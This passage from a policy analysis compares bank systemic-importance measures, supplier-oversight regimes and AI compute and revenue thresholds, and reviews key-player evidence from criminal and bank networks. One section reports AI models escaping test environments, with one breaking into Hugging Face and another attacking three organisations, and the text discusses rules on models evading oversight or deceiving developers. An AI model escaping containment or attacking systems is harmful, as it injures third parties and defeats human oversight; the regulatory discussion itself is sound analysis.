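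The Committee also caps the score for substitutability, the category meant to capture how hard a bank is to replace. In 2013, it found that this category had more influence than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody, so it capped the category score at 500. Without the cap, a bank with 15% of the sample's custody business, 12% of its payments and 1% of everything else would have a substitutability score of 933 and a final score of 267, putting it in bucket 2. With the cap, its final score is 180, putting it in bucket 1. The Committee said it would look for a way to remove the cap, but the text in force in August 2026 still contained it.

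Finally, the scores are relative, so they would not change if every bank doubled in size, even though a failure could then do far more damage. The Basel Committee also notes that when one bank corrects its data, every bank's score changes.

### Dividing the risk of a banking system

The Shapley value can be used to divide the risk of the whole system among the banks. In *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010) mostly measure the risk of a group of banks by its expected shortfall, which is the group's average loss in its worst 0.2% of cases. A bank's importance is the average amount it adds to this loss when banks are added to the group one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

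In an invented example, three banks, Ash, Birch and Cedar, would each lose $10 billion if they failed. Ash and Birch lend to the same property developers, and both fail in one year out of a hundred, when property prices crash. Cedar lends to farmers and also fails in one year out of a hundred, but a different one, when the harvest is bad. A group's risk is its average loss in its worst 1% of years. This is $10 billion for any single bank, and $20 billion for Ash and Birch together or for all three. It is only $10 billion for Cedar with one of the others, because they never fail in the same year.

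| Bank | Loss on its own | Shapley value | Loss in the system's worst years | System's loss when this bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Birch | 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Cedar | 10 | 3.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

If the three banks had identical balance sheets, the Basel indicators would give them the same score, because none of them measures whether banks lend to the same borrowers, as Ash and Birch do. The Shapley value reflects that overlap, and the three banks' values add up to the risk of the whole system.

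Tarashev and colleagues distinguish a bank's contribution to risk, in the Shapley column, from its participation in the system's worst years, in the next column. An insurer that covered losses in those years should charge by participation, so Cedar would pay nothing. A regulator trying to limit risk should use contribution. Participation can also be very sensitive to small changes. In one simulated system, five banks each had 7% of the total size and five had 13%. The researchers measured risk as the loss that the system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding. At first, this was the loss from two large banks failing, so the large banks' share of participation was 100%. When the banks' fortunes became slightly more correlated, it was the loss from four small banks failing, so the small banks' share became 100%. Their Shapley share changed much less, falling from 34% to 28%.

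### What makes a bank important in this model

The simulations need a model of why banks fail together. Bank i fails if the value of its assets,

Vᵢ = ρᵢM + √(1 − ρᵢ²) Zᵢ,

falls below a threshold that matches its probability of failure. M is a shock common to all banks, such as a recession, and Zᵢ is bank i's own luck. The closer ρᵢ is to 1, the more the bank's fate depends on the common shock. A bank that fails loses 55% of its liabilities.

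In this model, a bank's importance grows faster than its size. In one simulated system, the large banks were roughly five times as big as the small ones, but each accounted for 18 times as much risk. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) prove in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* that an increase in size raises importance more than proportionally, other things being equal. If a small bank's failure alongside certain others is enough to cause an extreme loss, a larger bank's failure alongside them would be too, but a small bank's failure may not be enough where a larger bank's is. The Basel buckets have a similar effect. A bank that scores 400 needs twice the percentage of extra capital that a bank scoring 200 does, so if its risk-weighted assets are also twice as large, it needs four times the amount.

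A bank's importance also depends on the other banks in the system. When the researchers split the same amount of small-bank business among 25 banks instead of five, the risk attributed to three unchanged large banks rose from about 4.2 to 6.3 cents per dollar of the system's size. Greater exposure to the common shock, measured by ρᵢ, also increased the risk attributed to a bank. In a system of 20 equally large banks, raising ρᵢ from 0.3 to 0.7 for half of them increased their combined share of the risk from 44% to 60%.

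The model accounts for shocks that hit several banks at once, but its weak point is that it leaves out loans between banks, through which one failure can cause another. Tarashev and colleagues acknowledge that these loans probably have a material effect on a bank's importance. The Shapley value could account for them if the worth function included them.

### Scores that start from one bank in distress

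The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed another popular measure, CoVaR, which estimates how large the system's losses could be if one bank were in distress. The last column of the table shows a simplified version. Its total of 50 is two and a half times the system's risk of 20 because it counts the property crash twice, once for Ash and once for Birch. Adding up removal losses also counts the same loss more than once when actors are complements.

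*Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence* (Bernardi, Maruotti and Petrella, 2018) extends CoVaR to several banks in distress at once and uses Shapley values so that the banks' contributions add up to the total risk. Among five large American banks, the ranking by importance changed dramatically during financial crises. A regulator that set capital requirements by such a measure would have to revise them during a crisis, when banks would find higher requirements hardest to meet.

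There is some evidence that Shapley measures track crises better. Rodríguez-Moreno, Mayordomo and Peña (2022), in *Derivatives Holdings and Systemic Risk in the U.S. Banking Sector*, compared five measures for 95 American banking groups from 2002 to 2011. Their own measure, which subtracts a bank's stand-alone risk from its Shapley value, performed best. It matched a timeline of crisis events most closely and most often moved before the others did. However, this tests whether a measure rises at the right time, not whether it ranks the right banks highest.

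### Why regulators chose indicators

The Basel Committee says it uses indicators because they cover many aspects of a bank's importance, are relatively simple, and are more robust than the available models. It also publishes the figures behind the scores, so a bank can work out how selling a business would change its score.

Shapley values are easier to calculate than they seem. Feng and Hu (2014), in *Measurement and Internalization of Systemic Risk in a Global Banking Network*, wanted to apply them to the banks of 182 countries, but there were far too many groups to check. They instead measured the loss from removing one country at a time from the full network, which is different from a Shapley value. Random sampling could have approximated the Shapley values.

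Agreeing on the worth function is harder. Tarashev and colleagues (2009) list the choices a regulator would face, such as which institutions belong to the system and whether to measure size by assets or liabilities. Estimates of how likely banks are to fail together usually come from market prices, which tend to be especially high while dangers are building up. Because of these uncertainties, they suggest sorting institutions into a few buckets rather than relying on exact values. The Basel method also uses buckets, but with a simpler score.

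The two approaches also differ on whether a bank's own riskiness should count. When Tarashev and colleagues applied their method to 20 large institutions using data from the end of 2007, the fourth most important was one of the smallest, because it was relatively likely to fail. The Basel method would leave out that likelihood. This is reasonable for a surcharge on top of ordinary capital rules, which already require more capital from banks with riskier assets, but it would be less suitable for deciding which banks to inspect first.

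### Suppliers that many banks share

Like Ash and Birch, banks can fail together because they share a weakness, such as a common technology supplier. If thousands of banks and insurers use the same cloud host, an outage there could interrupt all their services, even if their loans are sound. The European Union and the United Kingdom now oversee some of these suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. To decide whether a supplier is critical, the EU's financial supervisory authorities consider:

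- how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and total assets of its customers;
- how important those customers are to the financial system;
- how much they rely on the supplier for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace, because there are few real alternatives or because moving data and work elsewhere is difficult.

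The third criterion can reveal shared dependence that a list of direct contracts would miss. Suppose three banks each buy software from a different company, and all three companies run their software on cloud A. Each software company has only one customer, but all three banks depend on A. The authorities look for such cases in the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires financial firms to keep.

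In November 2025, the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as telecommunications companies and data-centre owners such as Equinix. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. If a supplier doesn't cooperate, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to temporarily stop using it. This threat is least credible against the most important suppliers, because their customers have no alternative.

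In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the supplier's services are, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The financial regulators advise the Treasury and also consider how easily customers could switch suppliers. The Treasury made its first four designations, all of cloud companies, in July 2026. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that a single failure can spread through the financial system when thousands of firms use the same suppliers.

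In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to the firms it designates as critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole system, and the government expects the number of designated firms to remain small. Form3, which processes payments, runs its services on several clouds at once. This protects it if one cloud fails, but also shows that one critical supplier can depend on others.

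Neither the nine British designations nor the first European list included OpenAI or Anthropic, although financial firms already use a lot of AI from outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure does not show how many of these systems depend on the same model. Banks that choose different developers can still share a weakness, because Microsoft hosts both OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators could use DORA's criterion on subcontractors to identify such a link.

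### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI regulator could not calculate anything like the Basel score today. Banks with exposures above €200 billion have to publish all thirteen indicators, using common definitions. Outsiders have to estimate even how much compute AI developers use. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind would put its share of five large developers' compute at the end of 2025 anywhere from 18% to 36%, even if Epoch's central estimates for the other four were exactly right. A register of compute contracts, like DORA's register of technology contracts, would be a good first step. Unlike the Basel indicators, it would also show which suppliers the developers share.

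The banking timetable would be too slow for AI developers and their suppliers. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, could end within months. The Financial Stability Board (2025) used data from the end of 2024 for its 2025 list. In the UK, capital requirements based on the 2026 list apply only from 2028 (Wraight, 2026, *PRA keeps HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered on G-SII list*).

Financial regulators also define a single actor in two different ways. The Basel Committee scores a whole corporate group, which for AI would put Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind together. The British regime names particular legal entities and oversees only some of their services. Scoring the group would better measure Google's overall influence, while naming services would make it clearer what an inspector may examine.

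The mathematics also carries over only partly. The proof that importance grows faster than size assumes that a bank adds no more risk to a large group of banks than to a small one. This is plausible when banks' losses partly offset one another, but it fails for chip supplier N, which adds nothing on its own and three training runs when all the other firms are present. A small firm that makes an essential part can therefore matter as much as a very large one, and a regulator that copied the Basel emphasis on size would overlook that small firm.

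The biggest difference between financial and AI oversight is the kind of harm involved. Financial regulators mainly worry about what happens when a firm fails, and they can require capital to absorb the losses or backup systems to keep services running. This approach suits the risk that a cloud outage interrupts services people rely on. But an AI regulator may also worry about what chip suppliers, cloud hosts and developers do when nothing fails, such as train a model that helps people make weapons. Extra capital would not prevent that, and a more reliable cloud host would make the training run easier to complete.

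## How do current AI rules choose their targets, and which groups do they miss?

Under EU and British financial law, authorities can designate a cloud host because banks depend on it. Laws written for AI mostly select firms by something easier to measure, such as how much compute a model took to train, how much its developer earns or how powerful a chip is. The main approaches are these:

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Who counts together |
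|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The provider, usually the firm that develops and markets the model | Anyone who trains the model on the provider's behalf |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the full duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | The developer | For revenue, all firms under common control |
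| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | The developer | As in California, plus joint ventures and groups acting together |
| US chip export controls | The chip's performance and destination | The exporter | The buyer and its ultimate parent |
| US cloud-customer rule of November 2026 | A customer based in a listed country that rents the equivalent of about 760 H100s | The overseas host | The customer and its owners |
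| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | A generative AI service for the public in China | The firm that offers the service | No size test, so nothing to add up |

### A European threshold with exceptions

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*, with amendments up to 27 July 2026). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

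Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so notification can come before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. But under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the risks would still need continuous attention.

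The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists criteria that include the model's size, training data, compute and reach. The law presumes reach to be high once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. This is the closest the Act comes to measuring dependence, but it covers only dependence on models, so the Commission can't use it to designate a cloud host, however many developers rely on that host.

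The compute threshold may change. The Commission gave reviewing it a higher priority than the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### Corporate groups in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers must report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

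A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are firms that control the developer, firms it controls, and firms with the same controlling owner. A start-up with no sales would count as large if Google owned it, but probably not if Google held a non-voting minority stake. Google and Anthropic are separate under this test, despite their many ties.

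The revenue threshold expressly includes affiliates, but the compute threshold does not. If two sister companies each performed 6 × 10²⁵ operations of the same training run, each could argue, on a literal reading, that it had not used 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes this argument harder, because its definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and groups of persons acting in concert.

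New York will also collect some information about ownership. A privately held large developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must name only those who own at least half. Anthropic would therefore have to name a 12% shareholder before going public but not afterwards, although other filings might still reveal the stake.

### Rules for chips, cloud customers and public services

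American export rules issued in October 2023 generally required a licence to send China any chip that scored at least 4,800 on "total processing performance", less than a third of an H100's score. The exporter needs the licence whether or not it trains any models. The newer cloud-customer rule closes a loophole through which a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips might rent them abroad. Both rules depend on where the buyer or customer is based.

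China's interim measures apply to firms that offer generative AI services to the public. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the firm must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, however much compute the company uses.

### The same four cases under each rule

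To compare these rules, suppose that all the developers below sell in the EU, California and New York, and earn more than $500 million a year:

- Developer X rents from clouds A and B and performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations at each, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.
- X and the other developers can do without either cloud, but not without both.
- Developer G trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Specialist D adapts it with another 10²⁵ and sells the result.
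- N supplies chips to both clouds and trains no models.

| Rule | X, renting from two hosts | Clouds A and B | G's model, adapted by D | Chip supplier N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binds X | Binds neither | Binds G, and D only in some cases | Does not bind N |
| California and New York | Bind X | Bind neither | Bind G, but probably not D | Do not bind N |
| US chip export controls | Do not bind X | Bind neither, unless they export chips | Bind neither | Bind N when it exports |
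| US cloud-customer rule | Restricts X's hosts if X is based in a listed country | Binds each if it is overseas and has such customers | Binds neither | Does not bind N |
| China's interim measures | Bind X if it serves the Chinese public | Bind neither | Bind whichever firm serves the Chinese public | Do not bind N |

X cannot avoid the EU or state laws by splitting its work, because it has to count all the compute it uses for a model, whoever owns the chips. But these laws rely on X to count honestly. The Commission can designate a model if it "becomes aware" of one that the provider failed to report. The hosts have billing records, but the Act does not require them to tell the Commission.

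The cloud-customer rule has the opposite weakness. If X were based in China and rented 500 H100s from each cloud, it would have 1,000 in total, well above the threshold, but each host would know only about its own 500.

None of the rules treats clouds A and B as a pair. The EU requires a provider to protect the physical infrastructure that holds its model, where appropriate, so a developer that rents has to get this protection from its host by contract. The host takes on some security duties indirectly, but the EU rule doesn't require it to report large training runs or give notice before it withdraws capacity. The American rule binds hosts directly, but it covers them based on their customers' nationality, not on how many developers would be left without a host if both clouds closed.

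Whether D has a provider's duties for the adapted model can depend on whether G discloses how much compute it used. Under the European guidelines, D normally becomes the provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A third of G's compute is about 6.7 × 10²⁵, so D's 10²⁵ is far too little. But if D does not know how much G used and cannot estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and D does become a provider.

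Two firms in a chain can also exceed the threshold together without either being presumed to have a model with systemic risk. If G used 8 × 10²⁴ operations and D, knowing this, added 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵. G's own model would be below the threshold, and D would have used slightly less than a third of G's compute. The Commission could still intervene, because it calls the one-third test only an indication.

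California counts the compute used for the original training run plus the compute the developer uses for any later changes. But it defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and D has used only 10²⁵ operations. D is therefore probably exempt, although removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute than that. In the EU, D may still have separate duties as the maker of a product that contains an AI model. China's measures bind D if it serves the public, but a rule that binds only D can backfire if G leaves the safety work to its customer.

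The model laws leave out N, which is reasonable for safety tests because a chip supplier cannot test its customers' models. But as a result, these laws also don't require N to report which hosts have its chips. Nvidia also trains its own models, so a model law could bind it as a developer without covering its much more important role as a supplier.

### When the harm and the duty fall on different firms

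In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In these cases, the firms harmed were not the ones with duties under the AI Act.

Hugging Face was not the provider of the models that attacked it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a platform like this is not even the provider of the models that developers upload to it. A cloud host would not have become the provider by supplying the compute for OpenAI's test either. To understand the whole incident, a regulator would probably need records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI can explain how the test environment failed, while Hugging Face is better placed to establish what the models reached.

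The European response has focused on developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the Commission's AI Office asked the two companies for more information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Since August, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales.

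It is unclear whether the Act applies to the two companies' incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

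The guidelines partly support the Commission. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require risk assessment throughout, including before release. But they do not bind the courts, and a model that never reaches the market may be outside the Act. The Commission would have an easier case if the escaped models were new versions of ones already on sale.

California's law covers internal use more clearly. A large developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. But the duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially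 higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer would therefore probably not have to report a break-in that injured nobody and did modest damage. New York sets a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but uses the same definition of an incident.

### Regulating firms or regulating models

The July disclosures are a good argument for entity-based regulation, which regulates large developers as organisations. Lawmakers first set out which firms are important enough to regulate, then apply duties to all their relevant work. A firm's security team and test environments serve many models and can fail before it releases any of them, so a rule that takes effect only when a particular model goes on sale would come too late to prevent such failures.

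Under entity-based rules, regulators also don't have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission admits that this is difficult, because developers merge, compress and retrain their models. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is a particular problem because the guidelines do not count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total. A firm could train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and distil it into one that needs only 2 × 10²⁴, and the threshold would cover only the first, even if their abilities were similar. Under an entity-based rule, the firm would have duties for both.

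The argument for model thresholds is that a firm's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with no revenue can train a very capable model if investors pay for the compute. California's legislature accepted this risk to spare smaller companies, and noted that smaller companies' models might need further legislation later. A revenue test can also treat two otherwise identical developers differently if one belongs to a supermarket chain. An advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, but the most suitable one at present.

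California combines the two approaches. Compute determines which developers the law covers, revenue determines which have the heaviest duties, and many of those duties then apply to the firm as a whole. This seems a sensible compromise for developers, but it doesn't cover hosts and chip suppliers, because a firm has to train a model before its revenue matters.

### Adding a test for dependence

Cen and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations produce an AI system together, and that mapping the links between them can show where a regulator is most likely to be effective. A law could use such a map to designate firms by how much depends on them. The removal loss offers one way to write the test:

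1. The regulator sets a threshold for the loss, such as three training runs, and a maximum group size, such as two firms.
2. It looks for groups no larger than this whose joint removal would cause at least that loss.
3. It ignores any group in which a smaller part would be enough on its own.
4. It designates every firm that belongs to one of the remaining groups.

In the invented industry, this test selects N on its own and clouds A and B as a pair. Without the third step, it would also select every developer, because removing N together with any other firm stops all three runs. If a third interchangeable cloud opened, the test would no longer select A and B.

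The duties should suit the reason for designation. A and B could be required to keep records of large customers, meet security standards and warn the regulator before withdrawing capacity, but they would not have to test their customers' models. The compute threshold would still apply to developers, so the new test would add to the existing rules.

### Cost, legal certainty and incumbents

One objection to such a test is its cost. The calculation is cheap, but finding out which developers could move, how quickly, and whether other hosts have room is expensive. The regulator would also have to update this information often and keep it confidential. It could limit the work by questioning only the few dozen firms that take part in the largest training runs, and recover its costs from them. New York already plans to charge large developers for administering its law. Still, a compute threshold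 is much cheaper for a regulator that only wants to know who is training large models.

The lack of legal certainty is a more serious problem. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version had a separate threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers replaced its test for which models are covered with California's. In Europe, companies have complained that the AI Act's technical distinctions are hard to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

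Dependence would be even harder for a firm to assess. A developer has the data to count its own operations, and the guidelines for the compute threshold accept estimates that are off by up to 30%. But cloud A cannot see how much spare capacity cloud B has, and if B closed, A would become indispensable without having done anything.

The regulator should name each firm in a formal decision, and the firm's duties should begin only then, so that no firm has to work out its own status. The AI Act already works this way for models that the Commission designates under its criteria. The European Commission's *Recital 111* presents individual decisions as a complement to the threshold, for models that are equally capable but fall outside it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.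 A host should be able to ask sooner, because a competitor's new data centre could make the host replaceable within weeks.

Designation might also entrench the largest firms. Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that established technology companies can already use their control of compute, data, models and distribution to decide which AI companies succeed. New duties could strengthen their position, since a large host can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than a small one. A host that has to check its customers may also learn about their plans, which is a problem when the host also develops competing models, as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX do.

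The proposed test partly answers this objection by leaving out small hosts that customers can easily replace. The regulator could address the conflict of interest by forbidding a designated host from sharing customers' information with its own AI developers or using the checks as an excuse to turn competitors away. Corrigan also recommends more competition among compute providers, which would give developers more alternatives, so fewer hosts would need designating. But cloud A would be unlikely to welcome a new competitor just to get off the list, because losing customers would probably cost it more than complying with the rules.

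## Does targeting by network position work in practice?

A formula can identify the actor whose removal would reduce activity most, but its accuracy depends on how well it predicts the other actors' responses. Testing those predictions requires cases in which a central actor disappeared. Such cases are rare among companies, so the best evidence comes from criminal networks.

*Spillovers in Criminal Networks* (Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues, 2024) lists other studies that have looked for key players among banks, firms in research alliances, areas of London during the pandemic, and districts in Africa and England. None of the listed studies is about AI companies, though there may be newer ones that are. Cen and colleagues' five measures for the AI industry include neither a key-player score nor a Shapley value.

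### What happened when offenders disappeared

Lindquist and colleagues used Swedish police records of people suspected of committing crimes together from 2010 to 2012. Of about 108,000 such people, 679 died. The researchers excluded 30 deaths from assault, because a gang conflict could both kill one member and change what the others did. They then compared the survivors' offences before and after the remaining deaths. The timing of these deaths was close to random, so the comparison measures the effect of real removals rather than simulated ones.

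People who had offended directly with the deceased committed 47% fewer offences in the year after the death. The fall was 15% for people two links away and 8% for people three links away, although the effect at three links was close to zero among people who had lost only one contact. The effect vanished when the researchers assigned the deaths to random people instead.

They also mapped the network around each of 643 of the deceased, up to three links away, to see whose death reduced total crime most. The average network had accounted for 12.8 offences a month, including the deceased person's own.

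| Measure of the deceased person | Fall in monthly offences if the person scored high | Fall if the person scored low |
|---|---|---|
| Number of direct links | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Number of offences | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The number of direct links was the best guide, probably because the effect faded quickly with distance, as it does in the eleven-player network when encouragement is weak. The comparison may overstate the advantage of direct links because the well-connected group was much more select. Only 19% of the deceased counted as well connected, while up to 70% counted as highly active. The study did not test intercentrality, so it supports targeting by network position but not the more complicated formula.

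Counting links would work less well for cloud hosts such as A and B, which have the most links in the invented industry but can replace each other.

An earlier Swedish study did test the formula. Lindquist and Zenou (2014), in *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks*, calculated the key player in 1,251 networks of people suspected of crimes from 2000 to 2002. They then looked at what happened to crime from 2003 to 2005 in networks where that person no longer appeared as a co-offender. The table shows how much more crime fell when the key player disappeared than when someone else did:

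| Alternative target | Predicted extra reduction | Observed extra reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A random person | 14% | 6.4% |
| The most active offender | 13% | 2.4% |
| The person with the highest betweenness | 7% | 7.3% |
| The person with the highest eigenvector centrality | 4% | 17.8% |

The formula correctly predicted the direction of the difference in all four comparisons, but its size in only one. The comparisons cover only networks where the key player and the alternative target were different people. Across all networks, the advantage of targeting the key player rather than the most active offender fell to 1.6%.

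Even these figures may not measure the effect of removal. In most cases, "disappeared" meant only that the police no longer suspected the person of co-offending. A gang that broke up for some other reason would lose its key player and commit less crime, even if the loss did not cause the drop. When Lindquist and Zenou counted only people who had died, emigrated or received a long prison sentence, the results were similar but much less precise. The 2024 paper, which replaces this one, largely avoids the problem by studying removals due to death.

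The formula also gave no answer for 37 networks, because the estimated encouragement was too strong for activity to settle. These networks contained 14% of the people and were on average more than five times as large as the rest. A regulator could face the same problem in the most tightly connected part of an industry, where it would most want an answer.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Who is the key player?*, used data on friendships among American teenagers to simulate removing individuals from the network. They found that removing the key player would reduce delinquency much more than removing the most active delinquent. According to Lindquist and Zenou, an earlier version of the study covered 1,297 teenagers in 150 networks and found that targeting the key player had an advantage of up to 35% over random removal. The 2020 simulation lets the remaining teenagers form new friendships,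 which is more realistic than a fixed network. But the researchers used the same model to choose the target and to predict the result, so the comparison cannot show whether the model is right.

### Evidence from firms and banks

König, Liu and Zenou, in *R&D Networks*, studied 1,186 firms and their research alliances from 1967 to 2006. Partners in an alliance learn from each other, but they may also sell competing products. The model has a separate term for each effect:

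qᵢ = μᵢ + φ Σⱼ aᵢⱼqⱼ − ρ Σⱼ bᵢⱼqⱼ

Here qᵢ is firm i's output and μᵢ is what it would produce without partners or competitors. aᵢⱼ is 1 if firms i and j are partners, and bᵢⱼ is 1 if they sell in the same market. φ measures how much a partner's output raises a firm's own output, and ρ measures how much a competitor's output lowers it.

The main estimates were about 0.011 for φ and 0.019 for ρ. Since 0.011 − 0.019 is negative, growth by a partner that is also a competitor directly reduces a firm's output. When the researchers allowed for the fact that firms choose their partners, φ rose to about 0.058, with a wide margin of error, and ρ hardly changed. On those estimates, the same partner's growth would directly increase the firm's output. The method of estimation could therefore determine whether a regulator counts Google and Anthropic, which are both business partners and competitors, as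 complements or substitutes.

König and colleagues then simulated research subsidies. Choosing the best subsidy for each firm raised total welfare by up to 80%, while giving every firm the same rate raised it by at most 3.5%. No government tried either policy. The most expensive targeted programmes also cost more than the uniform ones, so part of the gain may come from a larger budget. The firms with the largest optimal subsidies were not always those with the most patents, the largest market share or the most central position. Many of the 25 firms ranked highest for subsidies in 1990 had left the top 25 by 2005.

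For banks, the strength of the connection can change much faster. *Network Risk and Key Players* (Denbee, Julliard and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 banks in Britain's large-payment system from 2006 to 2010. Banks need reserves to make payments and can borrow them from one another overnight. A bank may hold more reserves when its neighbours do, because extra payments lead to further payments, or it may hold less, because it can borrow what it needs.

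The first effect was stronger before the financial crisis, when a £1 shock spread evenly across the banks changed total reserves by an estimated £5.37. The estimate fell to £1.43 during the crisis and to £0.85 after the Bank of England began buying assets on a large scale in 2009. In about three years, the banks' choices had changed from strategic complements to strategic substitutes.

In each period, two or three banks accounted for most of the risk. Before the crisis, a £1 shock to the most important one changed total reserves by almost £14 on top of the original pound. These banks were not necessarily the largest borrowers, and some net lenders also created substantial risk. The researchers estimated all these figures with a model fitted to real data and did not observe what happened when a bank left.

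Banks' importance changed over time mainly because how strongly they responded to one another changed, not because of changes in who lent to whom. A regulator with a perfect, up-to-date map of who lends to whom could therefore still rank the banks wrongly.

### What can mislead a ranking

A change of sign can reverse the order completely. Suppose that influence runs both ways along every link in the invented industry, and that there is no other rivalry. The removal losses in activity are:

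| Actor | Complements (a = 0.2) | Substitutes (a = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 5.67 | 0.07 |
| N, X, Y or Z | 3.79 | 0.70 |

A cloud is the best target when the firms' activities are complements, but removing one achieves almost nothing when they are substitutes, because its four neighbours then do more.

Missing links can distort the estimate of how strongly offenders encourage one another, as well as the map of their connections. Lindquist and Zenou worried that the police did not know about every partnership, so they added the unrecorded links that seemed most likely, increasing the total by 20%. The estimated effect of one offender on another fell by about a third, from 0.167 to 0.11. When they instead added 2,331 links that the police discovered only later, it fell to 0.13. These tests did not examine the ranking, but in the eleven-player network, who the key player is depends on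 the strength of encouragement.

The attempts to reconstruct supply networks give more direct evidence on rankings. They identified most of the riskiest firms in Ecuador but almost none in Hungary, which suggests that a regulator should test its method on a part of the network where it knows the true links before relying on it elsewhere.

Some links don't show up in the data because they stay inside one company. Denbee and colleagues identified loans by looking for a payment from one bank to another and a slightly larger payment back. This method misses a loan between two customers of the same bank, since no payment leaves the bank. Similarly, a map built from contracts and press reports may miss compute that a company provides to its own AI lab.

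Overseers may also need to know how much linked firms trade with each other. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* found almost twice as much average risk in an Ecuadorian soft drinks network when it included the amounts that firms traded. In another Ecuadorian network, made up of seafood processors, including the amounts made little difference. Cen and colleagues' map of the AI industry has no amounts, so nobody can tell from it which of these networks the industry resembles.

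The way researchers select firms, a weakness of Cen and colleagues' map, can also affect the results. In the rewiring study, the researchers chose Ecuadorian firms by starting with one industry and adding its direct suppliers and customers. For Hungary, they used an algorithm to find closely connected groups of firms. They suspect this difference partly explains why they found less scope for reducing risk in Hungary.

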